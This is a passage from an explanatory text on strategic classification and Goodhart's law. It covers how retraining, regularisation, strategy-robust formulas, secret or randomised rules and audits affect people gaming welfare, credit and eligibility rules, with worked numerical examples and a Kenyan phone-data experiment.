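Another remedy is to add a penalty that keeps a rule's numbers small, which statisticians call *regularisation*. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied a video platform whose predictions affect watch time, because it displays videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them for longer. Suppose a video's watch time is its quality plus twice the platform's prediction. For a video of quality 1, retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15, which keep growing without limit. With a penalty of 4 times the squared prediction, each new prediction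 is one fifth of the last watch time, so the predictions are 0.2, 0.28 and 0.31, and they settle at about 0.33.

The actual watch time at that point is 1.67, so the prediction is far too low. But the prediction for a video of quality 2 would settle at 0.67, so the platform still ranks the videos correctly. It can also use two rounds to work out how strong the feedback is. The prediction rose by 0.2 and then by 0.08, a ratio of 0.4, and multiplying this by 5 to undo the penalty gives a feedback strength of 2.

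Hardt's theorem requires that some part of the outcome does not depend on the prediction, and that the best new prediction is a straight-line function of the old one. Gaming like that in the welfare example breaks the second requirement, because the new weight is $1/(1+9w^2)$. A penalty still helps there. If the office adds $w^2$ to the average squared error and minimises the total, the new weight becomes $1/(2+9w^2)$ and retraining settles at a weight of 0.33. The error is 0.56, slightly better than the 0.60 of the stable rule without a penalty. But with a penalty of $10w^2$, retraining settles at 0.09 with an error of 0.83, because the office ignores most of what the bills reveal. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. To pick a good penalty, the office needs to know how easily people can game the rule.

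Another option is to search for a stable rule directly instead of retraining. This is easy when the rule has one weight. For rules with many weights, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once the response is slightly too strong for the guarantee, finding even an approximately stable rule is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists know of no fast method for that and doubt that one exists. Farina and Perdomo's random mixture avoids this difficulty because it does not require finding a single stable rule.

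### Stable rules that work badly

Retraining can also settle on the worst rule available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a short formula, which the following story about buses illustrates.

A city can run up to 100 buses. Demand is 0.75 times the number of buses, because people give up on a service that rarely comes. With $\theta$ buses and demand $z$, the net benefit is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$. If the city treats last year's demand as fixed, its best choice is to run $z$ buses, so it cuts the service from 100 buses to 75, then to 56 and 42, and eventually to none. The guarantee for retraining holds, since $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.75. But because demand responds to the service, the net benefit is actually $0.25\,\theta^2$, so every cut reduces it and 100 buses would have been best. The planners would find nothing wrong with their yearly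 fit, because each year they chose the right number of buses for the demand they had observed.

A stable rule can also be nearly useless when people game it. Frankel and Kartik showed that this can happen when the people with the least need are the best at gaming, because their inflated reports hide most of the differences in need. Refitting the rule then raises the weight on those reports to magnify the remaining differences, which makes gaming more profitable. For example, suppose the correlation between need and gaming ability is −0.99, and people differ about a quarter as much in how far they inflate their bills as in the original welfare example. By Frankel and Kartik's formula, the only stable weight is then about 3.5, with an error of 0.69. The original weight of 1 has an error of only 0.07 once the office has corrected the constant.

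A stable rule can also make accurate predictions partly by causing what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that if everyone paid the same rate, 70 percent of a risky group and 30 percent of a safe group would default. The bank raises the rate for the risky group and lowers it for the safe one, and after some retraining it forecasts 75 and 25 percent. These numbers are chosen to fit a model in the same paper, and in that model the forecasts are exactly right. But five in every hundred risky borrowers default only because the bank raised their rate.

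The optimal rule in this model is worse for the risky group. It forecasts default rates of 83 and 17 percent, but the actual rates become about 77 and 23 percent. The forecasts are wrong on average, yet their squared error per borrower is smaller because pushing both groups further from 50 percent makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Performative risk counts only the loss the rule-maker specifies, so if that loss is prediction error, minimising it does not protect borrowers. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but showed they are often undesirable.

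### Retraining a statute

A company can retrain a spam filter every night, but each revision of a law takes much longer because the new weight has to take effect, people have to respond, officials have to measure outcomes again, and someone has to amend the rule. Even Medicare's V28 formula relied on data about five years old when it took effect. In the original welfare example, the weight needs eight new fits to come within 0.01 of its stable value. If a legislature revised the law every three years, that would take 24 years, and households' circumstances would have changed for many other reasons by then.

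One advantage of leaving a statute in force for years is that people have time to finish adapting to it. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same rule always produces the same data, but in practice people take time to learn a rule, and firms take time to start selling advice about it. Data from the first few months may therefore show much less gaming than the rule will eventually cause. Anagnostides and colleagues cite research which found that learning can become more stable when the rule changes at a different pace from people's behaviour.

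Retraining also depends on fresh measurements of the outcome. The welfare office cannot refit its formula by comparing reported bills with past payments, because it used those same bills to set the payments. Caseworkers must establish the real needs of a new sample of households, including some that the rule turned away. This is expensive, and for some laws the outcome takes years to appear.

Retraining also makes it harder for people to plan around the law. When gaming is easy, a household whose bills are 100 dollars above average would receive 87 dollars extra in one period and 13 in the next, so it would struggle to decide whether it can afford a lease. Legislatures often soften such changes with transition periods, but then some people are under the old rule and others under the new one, and the next fit has to separate their responses. Frequent revision also makes people's responses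 harder to predict, as Lucas argued. An insurer or employer large enough to affect the data may change its behaviour for a year to influence the next version.

The Emirati plan for real-time measurement would shorten the delays, but it would not make retraining settle where people respond too strongly. In the easy-gaming example, a faster system would just switch between 0.87 and 0.13 more often. Human reviewers might notice the switching and stop it if they looked at several rounds together, not only at whether the latest amendment fitted the latest data.

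A government also has less reason to retrain than a private lender. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank which ignores its latest data will be at a disadvantage to its rivals, so competition pushes lenders towards a stable rule. A legislature is usually the only body that sets a given benefit, and it can keep a rule that no longer looks like the best fit. Suppose it had chosen the weight of 0.59 in advance. A new fit would give 0.74, and adopting that weight would raise the error from 0.29 to 0.37. A legal duty to keep the formula up to date would force officials to make that change.

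## Rules fitted to the behaviour they will cause

A rule-maker can work out how people would respond to each possible version of a formula, choose the version that will do best after they have responded, and keep it instead of repeatedly refitting the formula. This is called a *strategy-robust rule*, and it is the main technical answer to Goodhart-style adaptation. The rule-maker follows Lucas's advice by building a structural model of what people want and how much effort or money gaming takes, and using that model to fit the formula.

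### Choosing the weight in advance

In the welfare example, where half of the households can inflate their bills, a weight of $w$ gives an error of

$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

The error is smallest where $2w^3 + w = 1$, which gives a weight of 0.59 and an error of 0.29. Of that error, 0.17 comes from responding too little to need and 0.12 from gaming. If gaming is three times as easy, the second term becomes $9w^4$ and the best weight falls to one third. The table also includes a case where gaming is ten times as easy. An office that ignored the bills and paid everyone the same would have an error of 1 in every row.

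| Ease of gaming | Stable weight | Error | Weight chosen in advance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Three times as easy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Ten times as easy | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

The errors in each row are close, so anticipating the response reduces error only slightly compared with retraining that has already settled. The bigger advantage is that anticipation lets the office reach this level of error at once, whereas simple retraining takes several rounds or, when gaming is three times as easy, never settles.

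Anticipating gaming also cannot recover the information that gaming destroys. The office can only make gaming less worthwhile, and doing so means responding less to real need. At a weight of one third, if two households are equally able to game and one needs 100 dollars more than the other, it gets only 33 dollars more.

Frankel and Kartik made the general case for giving manipulable data less weight than the best fit would. Suppose the office lowers its weight from the stable value of 0.68 to 0.67. If households went on reporting the same bills, the error would rise by only about 0.00015, because errors change little near the best fit. But the lower weight also makes gaming less profitable, so households inflate their bills less, which cuts the error by about 0.006, forty times as much. The office therefore does better with a formula that fits its latest data slightly badly, as long as it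 commits to not refitting it.

### Rules with many features

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, extended this approach to formulas with several features and tested it on real people. In their model, the rule pays person $i$ the amount $\alpha + \beta' x$. Here $x$ is the list of the person's features, $\beta$ is the list of weights on them and $\alpha$ is a constant. Let $x_i$ be the person's natural features, meaning what they would be if nothing depended on them. Changing them by $d$ costs

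$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d' C_i\, d$$

where $C_i$ is a table of costs for that person. The numbers on its diagonal show how hard each feature is to move. The others show whether moving one feature makes it easier or harder to move another. A person who weighs the payment against this cost will choose the change $C_i^{-1}\beta$, so the features that the rule-maker sees are

$$x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta$$

If three separate features have costs of 1, 2 and 4 and each has a weight of 1, a person would raise them by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The welfare example follows the same formula. Households that can game have a cost of 1/2, so they inflate their bills by $2w$, while the rest have an infinite cost and do not inflate theirs.

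If $y_i$ is the payment that the rule-maker would ideally make, the strategy-robust rule solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i - \alpha - \beta'\left(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2\right]$$

An ordinary regression solves the same problem without the term $C_i^{-1}\beta$. Because that term contains the weights, including it accounts for the different data that a different rule would produce. The rule-maker needs to know how the difficulty of gaming varies across the population, but not which people find it easy.

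Björkegren and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with three features. The ideal payment depended almost entirely on the first feature, which was also the easiest to change, and a random half of the people found gaming ten times as easy as the rest. Ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on the training data and 4,198 once people responded. Retraining on the latest round made the error jump between high and low values, and the error was still above 1,000 after a thousand rounds. The strategy-robust rule reduced the weight on the first feature from 3.01 to 0.29 and had an error of 6.86.

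The error of 4,198 makes the contrast look larger than it is. Under the simulation's settings, the regression rule overpays easy gamers by about 91 and everyone else by about 9. Correcting the average payment would cut the error to about 1,700. Paying everyone the same would cut it to about 10, so the robust rule recovers only about a third of the variation in what people should receive. Björkegren and colleagues also tried retraining on all past rounds together, which reduced the error to 10.1 on the third rule and eventually to 7.19. The simulation is good evidence that an uncorrected rule can fail badly. The robust rule has a much smaller advantage over an office that keeps retraining on all its data, although that office would first have made two sets of terrible decisions.

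A strategy-robust rule can keep most of the weight on a feature that people can game. In another of their simulations, the people who deserved higher payments also found gaming easier, so gaming helped to identify them, as education does in Spence's model. The robust rule mainly lowered the constant and barely changed the weight on the easily gamed feature, which was 1.88 instead of 1.96. Its error was 10.4, compared with 20.5 for ordinary regression. When the people who deserved higher payments found gaming harder, the robust rule cut that weight to 0.31, and its error was 29.5, compared with 80.1 for regression.

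### Penalties on large weights

Standard statistical methods for keeping weights small can also reduce gaming, though they were not designed to. *Ridge* regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, who formulated the law, studied such penalties in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), assuming that the training data are free of gaming but people will later change their features at a known cost.

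If the cost of changing a feature rises with the square of the change, people change each feature in proportion to its weight. Each change raises the payment by the change times the weight, so the total overpayment is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is what ridge penalises. Suppose the welfare office has two equally good measures of need, and every household can inflate either one as gaming households inflate their bills in the original example. If the office uses a single measure with a weight of 1, each household gains 200 dollars by gaming. If it uses both with a weight of 0.5 each, each household inflates both by 100 dollars and gains 100 dollars in total.

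Another common penalty, the *lasso*, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and usually sets some weights to zero. It matches the overpayment when people can move each feature by at most a fixed amount.

Neither the lasso nor the ridge penalty accounts for how easy each feature is to game. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, one feature was somewhat more predictive than another but eight times as easy to change. As its penalty grew, the lasso dropped the less predictive feature first and kept the one that people were about to game. The strategy-robust method instead moved weight toward the feature that was harder to change. When all features are equally hard to change, this method behaves much like ridge.

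### Eligibility cut-offs

Many laws call for a yes-or-no decision rather than a payment in proportion to a score. In the first welfare example, households would hide up to 300 dollars of income to get under the limit of 800, because hiding a dollar cost them 50 cents and the benefit was 150 dollars. An office that anticipated this could publish a limit of 500 dollars instead. Households that earn 800 dollars or less could then still qualify, while for those that earn more, hiding enough income would cost more than the benefit. The money would therefore go to exactly the households the office intended.

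This works only if every household is willing and able to cheat. A household that earns 700 dollars and reports it honestly gets nothing, although the office meant to help it. One that earns 700 and hides 200 gets the 150 dollars, but the effort and risk of hiding income that should not have disqualified it offset 100 dollars of that gain. A legislature would also struggle to defend a limit that makes sense only if applicants lie.

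Computer scientists call the general problem *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the paper showed that even finding a nearly optimal rule is *NP-hard* in general, which means nobody knows a method fast enough for every case. Twenty yes-or-no features, for instance, produce about a million combinations an applicant could present, and a rule has to accept or reject each of them. Accepting one combination also admits everybody who can easily imitate it, qualified or not, and many applicants can imitate several, so the rule-maker can't judge the combinations one at a time.

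Hardt and his co-authors also found a fast method for certain kinds of cost. For example, the problem becomes easy if people differ only in their position on a single scale and anyone higher up can reach whatever someone lower down can reach. Any rule then ends up accepting everyone above some point, so the rule-maker only has to choose that point. The hardness result is also about the worst case, and a statute that uses three features leaves few enough possibilities for a computer to check them all.

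A more practical difficulty is that some people can game rules more easily than others. In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) studied programmes that should admit people who would benefit from them. His example is a subsidised credit-building scheme. An applicant can become an authorised user on someone else's well-managed credit card, which improves her credit record without changing her finances or how much the scheme would help her.

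In Bong's model, admission is worth 1 to every applicant, and each can raise her predicted benefit by at most $\rho$ before the cost exceeds 1. If the programme announces a cut-off of $k$, everyone whose real benefit is at least $k - \rho$ gets in. Setting $k$ equal to $\rho$ therefore admits exactly the people who would benefit, as long as $\rho$ is the same for everyone.

If groups differ in how much they can raise their scores, no single cut-off is right for all of them. Bong simulated three groups whose members could raise their scores by 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35 respectively. The table shows the average loss compared with admitting exactly those who benefit.

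| Cut-off | Loss from admitting people it harms | Loss from missing people it would help | Loss in the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| 0.77 (largest total benefit) | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| 0.90 (no harmful admissions) | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| 0.63 (smallest loss in the worst-off group) | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Separate cut-off for each group | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

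All of the corrected cut-offs do far better than the uncorrected one, but choosing among them is a political decision. With a cut-off of 0.90, people in the group that finds gaming hardest get in only if their real benefit is at least 0.55. Separate cut-offs nearly solve the problem, but Bong notes that institutions or the law may not allow them. In another simulation, he estimated the distances from people's behaviour instead of treating them as known, and the total loss still fell from 0.128 to 0.012.

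These losses don't include what applicants spend on gaming. When everyone can move equally far, Bong's correction admits exactly the right people, but somebody who would benefit only slightly has to raise her score by almost $\rho$, which uses up almost all of what admission is worth to her. Milli and colleagues identified this social burden, which falls on people the programme wants to admit.

### The experiment in Kenya

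Björkegren and colleagues believe their study was the first to apply strategy-robust rules to real people and measure the results. They modelled it on digital credit in Kenya, where apps use records of how people use their phones to decide who gets a small loan. In 2018, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's formula, then took 30,000 dollars in one day.

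The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over a thousand facts about their phone use, such as how many calls they made and when they sent texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants each week according to its predictions of characteristics such as their income or intelligence test score.

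The researchers first measured how hard it was to game each behaviour. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one kind of behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They estimated that one cent per item would lead a typical person to send about 29 extra texts a week, but to make only two extra calls and receive about one. Somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as somebody at the 10th.

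The researchers then fitted two formulas for each outcome, a standard lasso and a strategy-robust version. For income, the standard formula added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust formula added 0.54 cents for each call made and deducted only 0.11 for each text sent. It dropped the addition for texts received and instead deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, because evening texts were harder to manipulate.

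In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if its formula classified them as, for instance, high earners. The app randomly selected the formula and whether to show it. Participants who saw the formula also got a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. Across all the formulas, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 75 percent of the estimates when participants could see the formula, and in 39 percent when it was hidden.

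The table shows the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all outcomes.

| Formula | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23 percent and the robust formula's by 11 percent. When both were disclosed, the robust formula's error was 11 percent smaller than the standard one's, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. This result also held among people who had never earned rewards for the behaviour in the formula they faced, so earlier practice does not explain it. For an agency considering replacing a secret formula with a public one, the relevant comparison is between the disclosed robust formula and the hidden standard one, and the disclosed formula's error was 9.3 percent higher.

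The evidence is weaker for any single outcome. For income, the disclosed robust formula had a 5 percent smaller error, but with only 164 weekly observations the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The average over all outcomes may also overstate the usual gain. Björkegren and colleagues chose outcomes partly because the two methods gave clearly different formulas for them, a criterion not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this favours outcomes whose formulas are more sensitive to gaming.

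Phone use predicted some of these outcomes poorly, explaining only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence. At that level, a formula's error is only about 1.5 percent smaller than the error from paying everyone the same amount, so there was little accuracy for gaming to reduce or for a better method to preserve. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to a small and fairly uniform sample that they observed for a short time. They also limited each formula to three features so that participants could read it on a small screen. Both choices made the experiment easier to run, but it can't show how well the method would protect a formula that starts out accurate and uses hundreds of features.

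The stakes were also low. Participants could earn at most about 10 dollars a week, and each challenge ended after six days. Nobody had much reason to hire help or to spend months studying the formula, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did.

Their model of behaviour predicted an error of about 4.02 dollars for the disclosed robust formula, close to the actual 4.13. For the disclosed standard formula it predicted about 7.80, far above the actual 4.64. The researchers suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding formulas that are prone to gaming, and does not need to predict exactly how much gaming there will be.

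If so, cruder methods might do nearly as well. Björkegren and colleagues used their model to simulate a standard lasso restricted to the half of the features that were hardest to game. For income, it achieved about 96 percent of the robust formula's improvement. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than the unrestricted lasso, because it had lost some useful features. So an agency that knows roughly which features are easy to fake could sometimes get much of the benefit by leaving them out.

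### Measuring the cost of gaming before a law takes effect

In Kenya, the researchers could assign rewards at random for months before they used a formula. A legislature would have to do something similar, for example by giving different regions slightly different weights. The method can also start from an existing rule, but Björkegren and colleagues point out that this still requires random variation in how the rule treats each feature.

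Surveys are cheaper than measuring these costs directly. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. One respondent said that if the app paid by the second for calls, he would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The costs implied by the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a simulation, formulas built on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the robust formula's improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

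Underestimating how easily people can game a rule can be much worse than overestimating it. Suppose the welfare office picks a weight of 0.59 because it thinks gaming is as hard as in the original example, when it is really three times as easy. The error is 1.26, so the office would have done better to ignore the bills. If it instead picks one third when gaming is hard, the error is 0.46, compared with the 0.29 it could have had. An office that is unsure how easy gaming is should lean towards the lower weight.

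Small trials are likely to produce the more dangerous mistake. The model used in the Kenyan experiment assumes that gaming rises in proportion to the reward, which was roughly true for rewards of a few dollars. But some ways of gaming have a fixed price. A consultant might charge 50 dollars to arrange a household's paperwork so that the household qualifies. Nobody would hire him in a trial that offers 10 dollars, so the office would conclude that households can't game the rule. Many would hire him once a law paid 150 dollars a month. Medicare's insurers gamed in this way, spending heavily on searches of medical records once the payments justified it.

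Costs can also change after the rule takes effect. If phone companies make texts free, a formula based on the old price will underestimate how many texts people send. Björkegren and colleagues suggest building costs from market prices where possible, so that the rule-maker can calculate the effect of such a change without repeating the experiment.

Even a legislature that has measured the costs correctly must defend a formula that fits the existing records poorly. In the three-feature simulation, the strategy-robust rule had an error of 7.27 on the original records, compared with 0.25 for ordinary regression. A critic who tested both on those records would conclude that the government had picked a far worse formula, and officials would have to respond by explaining how they expect people to game the law.

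## Keeping rules secret or random

An office can keep its formula secret instead of publishing one that anticipates gaming, since people can't easily game a formula they can't see. There is some evidence that secrecy helps. Colombia's poverty scores showed no pile-up at the cut-off until local officials received the formula, and in the Kenyan experiment, disclosure raised a standard formula's error by 23 percent. Alternatively, an office can publish its formula and make gaming less worthwhile by adding randomness to its decisions or auditing people at random.

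### How secrecy, noise and audits reduce the gain from gaming

Suppose the welfare office's 150-dollar benefit depends on one of five figures on a form, and each figure costs a household 40 dollars in effort to falsify. A household that knows which figure counts gains 110 dollars by falsifying it. One that doesn't know would get 30 dollars on average from falsifying a single figure, less than the 40 it costs, and falsifying all five would cost 200, so it does best to fill in the form honestly.

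Randomness can discourage gaming even when the rule is public. In the first welfare example, households earning between 800 and 1,100 dollars hid income to get under the 800-dollar limit, at a cost of 50 cents per hidden dollar. Suppose the office instead announces that, after each applicant reports, it will draw that applicant's limit at random between 600 and 1,000 dollars. Within that range, hiding one more dollar raises the chance of qualifying by a quarter of a percentage point. That is worth only 37.5 cents, so hiding income no longer pays. The drawback is that an honest household earning 700 dollars is denied the benefit a quarter of the time, while one earning 900 receives it a quarter of the time.

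Braverman and Garg (2020) studied this trade-off in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. They point out that randomness never helps in ordinary classification, where it is always best to act on the prediction, but may help when people respond to the rule.

The office in this example doesn't need a lottery. It could pay the full 150 dollars to households with incomes of 600 dollars or less and reduce the benefit by 37.5 cents for each dollar above that. Hiding a dollar would be worth just as little as under the lottery, and households with equal incomes would get equal payments. Lotteries make more sense for things that can't be divided, such as a school place.

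Random audits add a possible penalty. A household that leaves its cash pay off the form collects 1,800 dollars a year. Suppose the office audits a share $q$ of recipients each year, and any household it catches must repay the money and pay a penalty $P$. The expected gain from cheating is

$$(1-q) \times 1800 - qP$$

If the office audits 10 percent of recipients and the penalty is 5,400 dollars, the expected gain from cheating is 1,620 dollars minus an expected penalty of 540, or 1,080 dollars. To remove that gain, the office would have to audit 30 percent of recipients or triple the penalty to 16,200 dollars. Raising the penalty would probably cost the office less, but few households on this benefit could pay it, and some of those charged would have made an honest mistake.

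Audits also catch only false statements, so they would miss the household that turned down a shift.

### When to announce what counts

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared telling students what an exam will cover with telling drivers where the police are. He found that the best policy depends on how hard it is for people to do what the rule-maker wants.

Suppose a course has ten topics and the exam covers two of them. Knowing a topic that comes up is worth 50 units of effort to a student, so if the teacher keeps the choice secret, each topic is worth 10 units on average. An able student, who needs 8 units of effort to learn a topic, studies all ten. A struggling student, who needs 20, studies none. If the teacher announces the two topics, both students learn those two and nothing else. Secrecy therefore leads the able student to learn more and the struggling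 one to learn less. A small firm might similarly ignore all of a hundred safety requirements if it can't tell which ones an inspector will check.

Uncertainty can also make people spread their effort. Jeremy Bentham recommended in 1830 that civil service candidates not know which part of their subject the examiners would test. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analysed this idea for an employer who wants effort on two tasks, when only the worker knows which one he finds easier.

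Suppose a hospital manager has ten hours a week to spend on waiting times and infection control. An hour earns 11 points on waiting times or 10 on infections. If his bonus is the average of the two scores, he spends all ten hours on waiting times. Suppose instead that a coin toss at the end of the year decides which score sets his bonus. If he dislikes risk, so that his satisfaction rises with the square root of the bonus, he does best with about 5.2 hours on waiting times and 4.8 on infections.

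The first scheme guaranteed the manager 55 points, while the coin toss gives him 58 or 48, so the hospital would have to pay him more to accept the uncertainty. A manager who didn't mind risk would still put all ten hours into waiting times.

Ederer and colleagues found that random weights do best when the worker is strongly averse to risk and only slightly prefers one task, and the employer badly needs both done. They compared random weights only with public schemes in which pay rises in a straight line with each score. They note that a public contract of unlimited complexity could achieve the same result at lower cost, but it would be hard to describe and understand.

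This approach depends on risk aversion, which seriously limits its use in legislation. Insurers and other intermediaries caused most of the damage in the cases described earlier, and they can spread their risk. An insurer with a million members cares mainly about the average payment, so uncertainty about any one member does little to deter it from gaming the rules.

A rule-maker can also reveal part of a rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) studied systems that publish a set of possible rules but don't reveal which one applies. For example, an employer might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, which is easiest for those already good at both.

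In one model, people change their features only if this guarantees success under every rule in the set of possible rules. Partial disclosure is usually best, because too much ambiguity also deters qualified people. For any given rule, widening the set can raise but never lower the effort qualified people need to be certain of passing. The model therefore includes a regulator who limits the set's width.

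### People learn hidden rules

Secret rules often become partly known. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the country's main credit score. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) showed in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that such partial knowledge can leave both the people who set a rule and the people subject to it worse off than full disclosure would.

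The lender in the earlier example wants borrowers with a natural score of at least 60, and sets the cut-off at 70 because anyone can add 10 points. If the cut-off is public, the right people get loans. If the lender hides it and applicants guess that it is 67, those with natural scores between 57 and 67 raise them only to 67, and those between 67 and 70 do nothing. The lender rejects them all, including everyone between 60 and 70 who would have got a loan had the cut-off been public.

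Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the lender's errors the *price of opacity*. In their model, hiding the rule only turns acceptances into rejections. Some of the people rejected as a result may be bad risks, so the price can be negative. But the price must be positive if hiding the rule changes more than twice as many decisions as the public rule gets wrong. For example, if the public rule gets 3 percent of decisions wrong and hiding it changes 10 percent, then hiding it corrects at most 3 percent of decisions and makes at least 7 percent wrong.

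The paper also reports simulations with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, in which applicants tried to infer the rule from other people's results. Hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. In the first case, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted under a public rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan without changing her record. But the lender had refused almost everyone she knew, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and was refused.

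These losses depend on the lender having set a strict rule that it expected everyone to know. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could allow for them, but hiding the rule makes those guesses harder to predict.

The problem can be worse if the hidden rule keeps changing. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, considered applicants who respond to past rules, as students do when they look up last year's admission cut-offs. They proved that, in the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by factors that include $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ measures how much weight people give to older rules. If each year's rule counts 0.9 times as much as the next one, that factor is 10. A legislature that left a good rule alone would avoid this problem, because last year's rule would still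 apply.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared hiding one fixed rule with announcing a random choice among several. Suppose a permit is worth 100 dollars to an unqualified applicant, who can forge either of two documents for 60 dollars each. If he knows which document the office checks, he forges it and gains 40 dollars. Now suppose the office announces that it will toss a coin for each applicant to decide which document to check. Forging one document would cost him 60 dollars for an average return of 50, and forging both would cost 120 for a return of 100, so he forges neither, even though he knows how the office decides.

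At 40 dollars per document he would forge both, and at more than 100 dollars he wouldn't forge even a document he knew the office would check. The lottery therefore helps only when gaming is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Geary and Gouk found the same pattern in simulations with three real datasets, where a lottery between two rules was up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single rule. Adding more rules made little difference.

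A hidden fixed rule did as well as the lottery or better while applicants had little information. In the card fraud dataset, it fell behind the lottery once applicants had pooled about 100 results. The simulated applicants started with a list of candidate rules and learned from results almost perfectly, so real people would probably need longer.

People who see many decisions are likely to learn a secret rule first. A household may apply once a year, while a consultant with 100 clients sees 100 decisions. Officials and former staff may already know the rule. Secrecy may therefore stop ordinary applicants from gaming the rule while the best-connected ones continue. It also gives no guidance to people willing to improve. A borrower who doesn't know that a smaller debt would help her has less reason to pay it down.

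### What an office can publish safely

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that officials and companies cite the risk of gaming far too readily to justify secrecy. New York City, for example, has cited it as a reason not to explain its school admissions lottery to parents. Decision-makers may also want secrecy because it can hide bias or careless work.

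They hold that a disclosure can seriously increase gaming only if all of these conditions are met:

- The features are an imperfect enough stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change in ways that help them.
- Changing those features is worth the cost.
- The change improves a person's result without making them more eligible or correcting an error.

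Reported cash income meets all four conditions in the welfare example. An applicant's date of birth fails the second, and wages that employers report to the state probably fail the third. The office could also publish where its training data came from and how often the formula is wrong for different groups, because applicants can't change either. Cofone and Strandburg would have the office disclose error rates first. If the rates were much worse for one group, the office would have to justify them or reveal more. Where full publication would cause gaming, an oversight body could see the details withheld from the public. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule is sometimes the best available.

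Their claim that highly accurate features are rarely open to gaming is less convincing. They compare two ways an employer might test for commitment to community service. Ten hours of volunteering is easy to fake and predicts commitment poorly, while five years at ten hours a week is hard to fake and predicts it well. They treat exceptions as rare, such as a gang's hideout, which identifies members only until they learn the police are watching it.

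But a feature can also be accurate because nobody has yet had a reason to change it. In the inflated-bills example, bills matched need perfectly in the old records but became useless once the office based payments on them. So accuracy in such records is weak evidence that an office can safely publish a formula. The direct evidence is how much money or effort people would need to change the feature.

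### Public law and random enforcement

Legislatures have less freedom than lenders to keep their rules secret. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king who wrote a code of law, kept it secret and decided cases by it. His subjects resented being judged by rules they couldn't know. Fuller concluded that publication, which he called promulgation, is one of eight requirements a legal system must meet. People can't follow a secret rule or tell whether an official has applied it correctly.

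The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation adds a more specific duty by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the data, and that a complex formula alone would not provide one. It suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an explanation can help people correct an error or improve, but it is just as useful for gaming the system. Member states can restrict the right by law for purposes such as taxation.

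The state can make its rules public without saying whom it will check. Tax law defines income publicly, but tax authorities don't announce which returns they will audit. Passengers can know that they must buy a ticket without knowing when an inspector will board. An eligibility formula is different because it determines what people are entitled to, so hiding it means hiding part of the law.

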